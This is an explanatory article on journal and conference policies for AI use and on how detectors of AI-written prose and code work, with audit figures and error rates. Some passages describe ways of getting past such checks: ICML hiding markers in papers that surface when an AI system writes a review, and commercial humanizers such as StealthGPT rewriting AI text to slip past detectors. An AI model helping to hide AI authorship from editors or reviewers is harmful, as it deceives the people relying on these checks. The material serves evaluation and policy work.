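COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines recommend retracting papers for "any form of misrepresentation", and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that they list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" as an example. ICMJE is milder, saying only that nondisclosure of AI use may require corrective action and may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Under a literal reading of COPE's wording, an editor could retract a sound paper over an undeclared AI edit. But the editor would first have to prove that AI was involved, and the paper itself rarely contains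 enough evidence.

Machine learning conferences have gone further. ICLR, one of the largest, announced that for 2026 it would reject without review any paper that made extensive undisclosed use of AI, and any paper with invented references, which it treats as a breach of its code of ethics by the authors. It uses detectors only to pick out papers for a closer look, and acts only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence, such as false claims or references that don't exist. A careful author can therefore hide AI use with little risk. Careless authors are caught through their errors, which is the same kind of evidence needed to enforce a rule holding authors accountable for what they submit.

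JAMA's August 2026 guidance moves closer to a human-authorship requirement. Authors must not use AI to generate references, and should not use it to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Authors had declared AI use most readily in letters and opinion pieces. Anyone who now drafts a letter with AI has a new reason to hide it, so a fall in declarations would not show that authors had stopped using AI.

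The best evidence on broken promises about AI use comes from reviewers. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each reviewer one of two rules. One banned AI altogether, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers stated a preference, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that anyone who broke their assigned rule could have their own submissions rejected.

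Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person reviewing on behalf of each paper had broken the agreement. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of these papers; the other 108 had no active submission that depended on their reviewing. The organisers also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because AI had written more than half of their reviews.

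The organisers had hidden markers in the papers that could surface in a review if an AI system wrote it. They used no general-purpose detector, and a person checked every flagged review. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They also concede that the markers were easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless reviewers, so 795 is a minimum. The reviewers they caught broke the ban even though they had chosen it or said they could accept it, and knew that their own papers were at stake.

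A journal can't easily do the same to its authors. The conference controlled the file that a reviewer would give to an AI system, but a journal doesn't control what an author gives a chatbot before submitting. The penalty also depended on reviewers having something of their own to lose.

Without such a test, the effect of a ban on AI in reviewing may fade quickly. After the AACR introduced a ban in late 2023, the number of reviewer comments flagged by its detector fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, then started rising again. In 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviewer comments.

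### Signing for the content instead

In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics*, Staiman proposes that journals stop asking most authors how they used AI. Each author would instead sign a statement beginning "I take full responsibility for all data, analyses, and interpretations in this manuscript". Authors would still tick boxes for AI used in data analysis, statistics or code, where it can affect whether others can reproduce the results, but they would not have to declare help with drafting, editing or translation. Publishers would correct or retract papers for errors, invented data or deception, but would not punish undeclared help with the prose alone. Some courts use a similar approach when they make lawyers certify their filings.

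A few journals already don't require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu quote the *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists*, which holds authors responsible for incorrect facts or plagiarised text that AI produces and leaves disclosure optional. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* doesn't ask about AI use because its editors cannot screen for it consistently.

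Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, takes nearly the opposite view to Staiman, though he was responding to He and Bu, who had described authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach". "I would describe it as a lie," Glynn says in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, comparing it to hiding a conflict of interest. He wants journals to end the exemption for "light editing", which has no clear boundary, and to retract papers more promptly when they clearly used AI improperly.

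The comparison with conflicts of interest is a good argument for keeping some disclosure. A scientist paid by a drug company also takes responsibility for the results, and readers still want to know about the money. How much the comparison supports disclosing AI use depends on what the AI did. Readers have good reason to care whether a model chose the statistical test, and much less reason to care whether it corrected the prepositions. Staiman's tick boxes would cover the first case. Glynn's rule would be clearer, but nearly everyone who uses a modern word processor would have to declare it, and editors would learn very little from that.

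Perlis thinks disclosure also helps by making authors consider, at least for a moment, that they are responsible for everything in the article. A responsibility statement could prompt the same thought without authors having to admit that they used AI.

Staiman's statement shares a weakness with the disclosures he wants to drop. It has authors confirm that AI "did not replace my judgment in analytical decisions", which is a claim about how the work was made that an editor can't check. The rest of the statement depends on somebody examining the content. One reader objected under his first article that judging papers on their merits is impractical for a publisher facing ten times as many submissions.

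A signature is also of little use if nobody can find the person who signed. COPE's guidelines recommend retraction when a journal cannot verify a paper's authorship, but by then the paper has already been published. An operator who submits papers under invented names can promise full responsibility as easily as deny using AI, so a journal that relies on the promise has to confirm before publication that the author exists.

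## Detecting AI-written text

An editor who doubts an author's declaration can run the text through a detector. The earliest detectors measured how predictable a text was, and this method produced some well-known failures, such as mistaking the US Declaration of Independence for AI writing. The leading commercial detectors are now neural networks trained on large numbers of human and AI texts. In 2026, researchers found that the best general-purpose AI models can match these detectors when simply asked whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

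### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every word that could come next and then choosing among the more likely ones. The same model can compute how probable each word in a finished text was, given the words before it. AI text tends to contain fewer improbable words than human writing.

The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text of N words w₁ to w_N,

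perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ]

Here p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th word given all the earlier ones, and the sum runs over all N words. Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words.

Suppose that after "The kettle", a model gives the next three words, "began to boil", probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.08, so the perplexity of the three words is 0.08 to the power of −1/3, or about 2.3. If the last word is instead "sulk", with a probability of 0.0005, the perplexity rises to about 23. A detector of this type would treat the second sentence as more likely to be human-written.

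An average doesn't show how the surprises are spread through a text. The original version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, therefore also used "burstiness", the variation of perplexity across the text, according to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). The idea is that people mix plain sentences with odd ones, whereas AI text is more even.

Later methods refined the comparison. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a text and measures how far the text's probability falls. A large fall suggests that AI wrote the text, because a model's wording is already close to the most probable version. Binoculars measures how improbable one language model's predictions are according to another, as Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) explain in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*.

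The basic weakness of perplexity-based detection is that human writing can be predictable too. The Declaration of Independence appears so often in training data that models assign its words high probabilities. Text that a person writes in simple, common words can also have low perplexity. Calculating perplexity exactly also requires the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models.

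### Training a classifier on its own mistakes

To build a trained classifier, developers give a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "AI", and training adjusts the network until it separates them. The developers don't have to specify how the two kinds of text differ. Emi and Spero describe how their company, Pangram Labs, built its detector this way. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For each human text in the training set, they had a language model write a "mirror", an AI text on the same topic and of about the same length. Otherwise the network might have learned to separate the texts by topic or length.

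Performance levelled off at about 40,000 random training examples per genre, and accuracy didn't get above 98%. Emi and Spero think this is because most texts are easy to classify. After training on a few product reviews, the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, and because it learns from its errors, it learns almost nothing from thousands more. The human texts it still misclassifies are rare, so a random sample contains few of them.

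The company therefore ran the partly trained network over the whole pool of human texts and collected up to 10,000 per genre that it had wrongly flagged. It generated a mirror for each, added both versions to the training set and trained the network again, repeating the cycle for as long as it helped. Without the mirrors, the network might have learned to pass any text on those topics, including AI text.

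The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on human texts that the company had kept out of training, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. These are the company's own figures, from texts written before most people had read much AI prose. Writing by people who have since picked up its style may be harder to classify.

### The University of Chicago audit

Jabarian and Imas published their audit at the University of Chicago in August 2025. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and at a similar length. Jabarian and Imas then tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and RoBERTa, an older open-source detector trained on GPT-2 output.

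The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the genres in each length group. The rates for missed texts also cover all four AI models.

| Texts | Error | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (novels, résumés) | Human text flagged | 0% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.5% | 53–69% |
| | AI text missed | 0% | 0–0.6% | 0–3.2% | 0.5–22% |
| Medium (news, blogs) | Human text flagged | 0–0.1% | 0–0.3% | 0.5–1.0% | 65–78% |
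| | AI text missed | 0–1.0% | 0–2.1% | 0–4.5% | 6–29% |
| Short (reviews) | Human text flagged | 0.5–0.8% | 1.7–2.2% | 1.0–2.4% | 31–52% |
| | AI text missed | 0–2.0% | 0–4.5% | 0.5–7.0% | 17–51% |

Long texts averaged about 800 to 1,000 words, medium ones 200 to 460, and short ones 80 to 130. RoBERTa was often little better than guessing, so a jury that picks a free detector from the internet may get far worse results than the commercial detectors did.

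These figures overstate the performance of all the detectors. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated human from AI writing in the same texts they used for the test. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. An editor can't tune a detector this way without already knowing which submissions are AI-made.

Another test used fixed thresholds. At 0.5 for every genre, Pangram still flagged no human texts but missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human texts and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of AI texts. OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% of human texts but missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

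Accuracy fell further on passages of fewer than 50 words. GPTZero missed up to 20% of AI-written reviews and blog posts of this length, and Pangram missed up to 7%. On news passages this short, miss rates reached 44% for GPTZero and 22% for Pangram, though these rates seem to be based on only nine passages per model. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of very short human texts in any one genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. OriginalityAI returned errors for some passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this test.

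Finally, they ran every AI text through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any genre and OriginalityAI at most 21%, but GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. StealthGPT also damaged some texts. In a news story about a training bill, for example, it added several garbled sentences and a state employee who wasn't in the AI text. They tested only one humanizer, on its default settings, so the results are weak evidence of what a determined operator could do.

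### Fixing the false positive rate first

A score of 0.9 means different things on different detectors. Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions start from the false positive rate they can tolerate, which they call a policy cap. An institution with a cap of 0.5% would run a detector on a collection of human-written texts and set the threshold just high enough that it flags no more than 0.5% of them. It could then compare detectors by how much AI text each one misses under the same cap.

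With the share of human texts wrongly flagged capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of any model's texts, OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed at most 2.9%. Its results changed so sharply because it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It gave those texts such high scores that it could meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing.

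GPTZero says the researchers used the wrong field from its output. They used the average of the AI probabilities for individual sentences, but the company says they should have used its classification of the whole document. When the company re-ran the test on the same texts, GPTZero and Pangram each wrongly flagged one human text, while GPTZero missed 52 AI texts and Pangram missed 85.

Jabarian and Imas list the disputed field in their appendix, so the objection seems fair. The re-run is less convincing because it used a December 2025 version of GPTZero, newer than the study, while the Pangram results appear to date from the original data collection. The improvement could come from the correct field, the newer version or both.

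Testing a cap on the false positive rate also requires enough human texts. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but with 1,992 texts a single false positive is a rate of 0.05%, so they couldn't tell whether a detector met the cap. The cap holds only for writing like the sample, so a threshold set on newspaper articles may not meet it on essays by 14-year-olds.

### Whether detection has kept up with newer models

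The AI models in the Chicago audit are now well out of date. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. It compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. It isn't fully independent, because one of the twelve authors works at Pangram. The researchers gave each general-purpose model one document at a time, without web access, and asked who had come up with the ideas and who had written the prose.

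Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-generated ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of the human texts and caught 97.3% of the AI ones. Pangram's result suggests that its false positive rate is below about 0.03% for similar texts, but doesn't prove that it is zero.

A detector with these error rates would wrongly flag at most about three of the human essays in Schnell's hypothetical set of 10,000, instead of 495. It would correctly flag about 97 of the AI essays, instead of 95.

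Some of the 24 datasets contain text from older models, so the overall figures don't establish how well detectors handle the newest ones. Desai and colleagues also tested the detectors on 200 stories that people published or AI generated after the detectors' training ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The Decoder reports that in a 2026 test by the research organisation Epoch AI, three commercial detectors missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text from that year's models. So detectors have largely remained accurate on undisguised AI text as the models have improved.

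The newest models may have more recognisable styles than their fluency suggests. When given texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified which company's model wrote 98% of them. The texts included some from two models released after it.

General-purpose models have also become much better detectors. In a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 classified 55% correctly, and Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026 classified 94% correctly. In May 2026, people mocked the magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues think that asking Claude would have been reasonable just a few months later. The choice of model still matters a great deal, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.2% of the human texts as AI-written.

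Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at standard prices and $376 with Pangram. A general-purpose model also gives reasons and quotes supporting passages, which a jury can check against the text. But the reasons can be bad. For example, Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a mention of a date before 2022 as proof that a human wrote the text. When it did this for human texts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

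False positives may be more common in new writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but nobody knows which detector was right. Researchers can trust that a text from 2019 is human, but for a text from 2026 they usually have only the author's claim. The low error rates were therefore measured mostly on older writing, while enforcers now have to judge new writing.

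### Polished text, mixed text and borrowed ideas

Detectors do much worse when AI has polished a person's draft. In the 8,539 documents Desai and colleagues used, a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Opus 5.5 labelled the prose as AI in 82% of them, while ProseLens, a trained detector, did so in only 46%.

Some of the rest may not have been mistakes. The researchers counted human text as AI prose if it had passed through a language model at all, and one dataset included edits that typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold, so the researchers didn't score Pangram on these documents. Its low error rates therefore don't cover AI editing of human text, which is one of the most common ways of using AI.

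Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, match each human text with an AI rewrite of it, an AI text on the same topic, and an AI rewrite of that AI text. Researchers can then tell whether a detector reacts to where the content came from or to the rewriting.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict cap on false positives, partly because a detector would then be unlikely to flag students who use AI only to correct grammar. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, since each of their texts was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. A strict cap also can't distinguish forbidden rewriting from permitted correction when both change a text by about the same amount.

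A detector has to combine many small judgements to label a text that contains both human and AI passages. Pangram divides a text into segments, scores each one and produces an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). The label for a short passage may be less reliable than the overall label because the passage contains less evidence. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports small trials with Pangram 4.1 which suggest that the result for a passage may depend on the surrounding text. The trials were too informal to yield an error rate. The article also notes that, according to Pangram's documentation, the detector is not meant to judge AI translations or reference lists. It warns that extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors.

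Detecting ideas borrowed from AI is a separate problem, and the Caine Prize's phrase "own thinking" seems to cover such ideas. Desai and colleagues tested 50 stories that people had written in their own words from an AI model's ideas. Fable 5.2 identified AI as the source of the ideas in 49 of them, Opus 5.5 in 32, and IdeaLens, a detector trained for this task, in 34.

This result is striking, but it covers only 50 stories, and the dataset they came from had no comparable stories that people had written from their own ideas. A model might have been reacting to something else about these stories. An organiser should want a comparison with stories people plotted themselves before accusing anyone of borrowing a plot.

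### Second-language writers and poets

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and found that the detectors were consistently biased against the writers. The likely reason is that learners tend to use common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. Detectors can treat this predictability, measured as low perplexity, as a sign of AI authorship.

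Later detectors have done much better on this kind of writing. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of its training data. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and about five (0.09%) of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. They also tested an October 2023 version of GPTZero on the TOEFL essays and measured a false positive rate of 7.7%, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" didn't count as a flag. The GPTZero figures come from a competitor and describe an old version.

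The corpus that Desai and colleagues used in 2026 included 657 essays by English learners. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the human-written English texts, so it presumably flagged none of these essays. But the essays had been public for years, and Pangram's developers may have used them in training.

The evidence is thinner for languages other than English. Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human-written documents out of their false positive rates because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of the non-English ones. In July 2024, Emi and Spero reported accuracies between 98.1% and 99.95% in seven non-English languages, again on their own tests.

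A detector without this bias can still affect second-language writers more than others. The JAMA Network's declarations suggest that these writers use AI more, so a detector that accurately flags AI-polished prose will probably flag them more often. Whether that is fair depends on what the rule was meant to prevent.

There are hardly any figures on how accurate detectors are for poetry. The Chicago audit contained no poems. Desai and colleagues used one dataset that includes poetry but didn't report a separate error rate for it. Detectors may be less reliable on poems because many are short. A sonnet has about as many words as the short reviews on which Jabarian and Imas found more errors, and a haiku has far fewer than 50. Set forms and stock phrases could also make a human poem unusually predictable. A poetry prize that wants to use a detector should first test it on many older poems, which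 nobody could have written with AI.

### Why two good detectors can disagree

*AI use in American newspapers* compared 2025 versions of Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The detectors disagreed about 118 articles. GPTZero agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, even though the researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. The comparison can't show which detector was right when they disagreed.

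AI detectors sometimes disagree because the companies that make them set different thresholds. A company very worried about false accusations will label a borderline text human, while one that wants to catch more AI use will flag it. The companies also train their detectors on different texts, so the detectors fail on different kinds of writing.

Two detectors can analyse every sentence in the same way and still reach different verdicts. Suppose AI wrote eight of an article's 40 sentences. A detector that averages over all the sentences might report 20% AI and label the article human, while one that checks for any substantial AI passage might label it mixed. Both detectors assessed the sentences correctly, but an editor who sees only the labels would think one of them was wrong.

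When two detectors agree, as they did in the Goncourt case, the second adds some evidence, but less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. A false positive from both would be very rare if their errors were independent, but both may misclassify a human text for the same reason, such as unusually formulaic prose or the author's use of a grammar tool.

### Estimating the AI share of many texts

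The obvious way to estimate how common AI writing is across a whole journal or competition is to run a detector on every text and count the flags. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) used the detector Pangram on 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024, and it flagged 105 of them (0.3%) as containing some AI text.

When AI use is this rare, even a tiny false positive rate distorts the count. At a rate of 0.1%, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 33 reports, almost a third of the total. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them:

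AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

A maximum-likelihood mixture estimate doesn't need a verdict on any text. The researcher takes one collection of texts known to be human and another known to be AI-made, and measures how often certain words occur in each. The texts under study are then treated as a mixture of the two, with an unknown AI share α. The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed texts most probable, which means the value that maximises

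L(α) = Σ ln[ (1 − α) × P(xᵢ) + α × Q(xᵢ) ]

where P(xᵢ) is the probability of the words in text i if a person wrote it, and Q(xᵢ) is their probability if AI did. Liang and colleagues published a study in 2024 that estimated AI use in conference peer reviews from the reviews as a body. He and Bu's estimate for journal abstracts also relied on word frequencies.

For example, suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI abstracts, and a researcher finds it in 3% of 10,000 new abstracts. The best estimate is that AI wrote 20% of the new abstracts, because 80% of 1% plus 20% of 11% equals 3%. With this many abstracts, chance would usually shift the estimate by no more than about three percentage points.

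The same word is nearly useless for judging one author. An abstract that contains it has a 73% chance of being AI-made, so more than a quarter of accusations based on the word would be false, and 89% of AI abstracts don't contain it. The estimate for the whole group works because it depends only on how often the word appears overall, and chance differences between individual texts largely cancel out.

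Larger samples don't fix an error in the starting assumptions, though. If people have picked up the word from reading AI text and now use it in 2% of their abstracts, the true AI share in this example is 11%, not 20%. If new models avoid the word, the estimate will be too low. Researchers therefore need recent samples of both human and AI writing, and recent text that is certainly human is hard to find.

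An organiser who bans AI can use a group estimate to get the missing base rate without accusing anyone. This requires a large competition, however. With 100 entries instead of 10,000, chance could shift the estimate in this example by more than 30 percentage points.

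## Detecting AI-written code

Software maintainers have a harder time than editors telling whether AI wrote a contribution, because code allows less variation than prose. A programming language accepts only certain constructions, and projects often narrow the choice further with style guides. Many also use formatters, programs that rewrite spacing and line breaks to one standard and so erase some of a programmer's habits.

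Detectors built for prose do poorly on code. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on a sample from about 80,000 files, half of them human code from 2008 to 2010 and half the output of 11 AI models. Some detectors rarely flagged human code and others caught most of the AI code, but none did both.

The earliest prose detectors measured how predictable a text is, but this method hardly works on code. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six such measures, allowing each to flag 1% of human files. On average, none caught even 1% of the files containing AI code, so flagging files at random would have worked slightly better. When AI had written the whole file, all six tended to score the code as more human-like than human code.

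People and AI tools also edit the same files. An assistant may complete one function in a file that people have maintained for ten years, and a programmer may then change half of what it wrote. A maintainer learns little from a single "human" or "AI" label on such a file, and often needs to know which lines AI wrote.

### Unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar kinds of code

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains 2 million code samples in nine programming languages, with AI code from 77 models. It tests detectors on three tasks: separating human from AI code, identifying the model family that produced a sample, and sorting code into human, AI, hybrid and adversarial. Hybrid code is human code that AI rewrote or completed, and adversarial code is AI output designed to look human.

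They scored detectors by macro F1. For each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each label, precision is the share of the detector's assignments that are correct, and recall is the share of samples belonging to that label that the detector identifies. Macro F1 combines the two into one score per label and averages those scores with equal weight, so a detector can't score well by getting only the most common label right.

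For the first task, the detectors trained on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++. The test also included other languages, research code and general-purpose software.

| Code in the test | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar kind, familiar languages | 0.63 |
| Familiar kind, new languages | 0.42 |
| New kind, familiar languages | 0.20 |
| New kind, new languages | 0.21 |

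None of the trained detectors beat random labelling, which would have scored 0.46 on the test as a whole. Their scores fell more on unfamiliar kinds of code than on unfamiliar programming languages. Orel and colleagues found that the detectors relied too much on stock phrases from programming contests, such as "class Solution", which have nothing to do with AI. The researchers also read the human samples that every detector misjudged and found no consistent signs of AI style. They concluded that this code fell outside the range of human code in the training data. A programmer with unusual habits could face a false accusation for the same reason.

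Orel and colleagues say they weren't trying to build the best possible detectors, and a later system did much better in a competition, SemEval-2026 Task 13. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) says the competition's training data also consisted of algorithmic code in the same three languages. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) report that the later system had a macro F1 of 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on a test with new languages and new kinds of code. Performance therefore doesn't have to collapse on unfamiliar code, but a macro F1 of 0.845 still implies many errors, and the score doesn't show how many of them were false accusations.

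On the third task, the best detector labelled 58% of hybrid code as fully AI-generated, 39% as hybrid and 2% as human. A project that bans AI altogether would reject code with either of the first two labels, but one that allows AI help and bans only wholesale generation would wrongly reject more than half of the hybrid code. Both projects would also have trouble because the detector put 23% of human code in one of the other three categories.

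### Comparing two language models

Xu and colleagues built a detector for any file that contains AI code, however little. They started with a small language model for code and made two versions of it, one tuned on AI-written files and one on human-written files. For each token x_t in a file, the detector computes

s_t = ln p_AI(x_t | earlier tokens) − ln p_human(x_t | earlier tokens)

where p_AI and p_human are the probabilities that the two versions give to that token.

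Suppose the AI-tuned version gives the next word of a comment a probability of 0.30 and the human-tuned version gives it 0.10. The score is ln 0.30 − ln 0.10, or about 1.1, which is evidence that AI wrote the comment. If both versions give a closing bracket a probability of 0.99, the score is zero, because the bracket is equally predictable whoever wrote it. The subtraction removes the general predictability that causes errors in simpler methods. When Xu and colleagues used the AI-tuned version's probabilities alone, the share of AI-involved files caught fell from 47.1% to 0.5%.

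The simplest version of the detector averages the scores over the whole file. A second version groups the lines into blocks of 8 or 16 and uses a small neural network to estimate, from each block and its surroundings, whether AI was involved.

The researchers made matching training files by having one AI model summarise a human file as a specification and another write a new file from it without seeing the original. They tested the detector on 11,773 files with AI involvement and 2,541 human files. The table shows the percentage of AI-involved files each method caught when it flagged 1% of the human files. The classifier in the first column used the same small language model and training files but learned to label stretches of code directly.

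| How AI contributed to the file | Classifier | Average over file | 8-line blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it from a specification, same models as in training | 61.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| Wrote it from a specification, other models | 48.0 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Saw a human file and wrote its own version | 50.8 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| Refactored a human file in place | 17.8 | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| Completed a file that a person had begun | 3.7 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
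| Filled gaps in a human file | 1.7 | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| Average | 30.5 | 47.1 | 48.4 |

The 16-line version also averaged 48.4%. This average counts the six kinds of AI use equally, so a project's detection rate would depend on how its contributors use AI. A contributor who has an agent write whole new files will probably be caught, but one who has it fill gaps in existing files probably won't be, partly because there is less AI code to find and partly because the AI imitates the names and layout of the surrounding code. In the three kinds of file that mixed human and AI code, the 8-line version caught 11% of files when AI had written less than a fifth of the lines, and 48% when it had written at least four fifths.

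Formatters hindered detection only slightly. Given one AI-involved file and one human file, the simplest version of the detector ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and 80% of the time after all formatting was erased. Comments mattered far more. Leaving them out cut the detection rate from 47.1% to 21.4%, and with only the code itself it was 6.4%. Much of what the detector picks up is therefore the English prose that explains the program.

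To check for false accusations, Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, using thresholds they had set beforehand. Different versions of the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of these files, but the rates varied widely by language. The simplest version flagged 0.16% of Go files and 1.42% of PHP files. The 16-line version flagged no PHP files, 2.2% of C files and 4.3% of Dart files, though there were only 255 Dart files. A maintainer who wants no more than 1% of human-written files flagged would have to test the detector on older code in the project's own language.

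The detection rates are harder to apply to a real project. Xu and colleagues call their results an upper bound because they used only a few AI models and prompts. On another public collection of code, a version that scored individual lines caught 14.5% of AI-involved files at a 1% false positive rate. After training on that collection, it caught 94%. The researchers conclude that most of the difference between human and AI code in such collections comes from how the collection was made. A maintainer can't easily retrain it the same way, since that would take a large set of contributions whose origin is known.

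### Finding the AI lines

Detectors are much worse at locating AI code within a file. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) took Python files from a collection released in 2019 and had AI models replace selected passages with their own code. The better of two existing detectors reached an F1 of 0.56 on single lines and 0.48 on whole passages by one author.

Xu and colleagues raised the line score to 0.625 on the same files without extra training. But when given one AI line and one human line, their detector ranked them correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The typical AI passage in these files was two lines long, which leaves little to analyse. On their own test files where AI had completed everything after a certain point, the detector ranked lines correctly 93% of the time.

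False positives are also far more common for lines and blocks than for whole files. In the files from before 2022, the detector flagged 17.3% of lines and 9% to 10% of blocks, but it used looser thresholds than for whole files, so the rates aren't directly comparable. At the line rate, a 200-line file written entirely by a person would have about 35 flagged lines on average. A reviewer could easily mistake these for proof of which lines AI wrote, and Xu and colleagues warn against showing them to reviewers without separate calibration.

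### A thousand contributions

Suppose a project receives 1,000 single-file contributions, 300 of which contain AI code. It uses a detector that catches 48% of such files and wrongly flags 1% of files without any AI code.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with AI code | 144 | 156 |
| 700 without | 7 | 693 |

About 95% of the 151 flags are correct, so a flag is a good reason to ask the contributor questions. The project still misses more than half of the AI contributions. The absence of a flag is weak evidence of human authorship, because 18% of unflagged contributions contain AI code, compared with 30% of all contributions.

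If contributors use AI only to fill gaps in existing files, the detector might catch about 10% of the 300. The project would then have 30 correct flags, 7 wrongful ones and 270 misses. Larger contributions also give the detector more chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes were independent, almost 10% of contributors who change ten files would have at least one human-written file flagged.

### Whether detectors become obsolete

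*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) argues that detectors have a limited useful life because new AI models keep replacing the ones they were tested on. The experiment used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI systems, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

Two specialised detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.00 on every AI system. According to the abstract, they classified almost every sample as AI-generated. The F1 is zero because Djire calculated it for recognising human code. For each AI system there were 18 human and 18 AI programs. A detector that labels all 36 as AI gets 18 right, which is an accuracy of 0.50, but it recognises none of the human programs, so its F1 for human code is zero. Its F1 for AI code would be 0.67. Such a detector is no more accurate than random guessing, and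 a maintainer who used it would accuse every human contributor of submitting AI-written code.

Some detectors in AICD Bench probably failed in a similar way. Six of the simpler ones scored exactly 0.18 on the first task, the score a detector would get by giving every sample the less common label.

The experiment is weak evidence that detectors lose accuracy as new AI models appear. Its human and AI programs come from a dataset published in early 2024, around the same time as the two detectors, so newer models can't explain the failure. Still, it shows that a detector with good published results can fail on somebody else's data. To measure how quickly a detector loses accuracy, a researcher would have to test it on successive generations of models. Both versions of Xu and colleagues' detector in the table above did better on models left out of training than on familiar ones, but the two groups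 of models were from about the same period.

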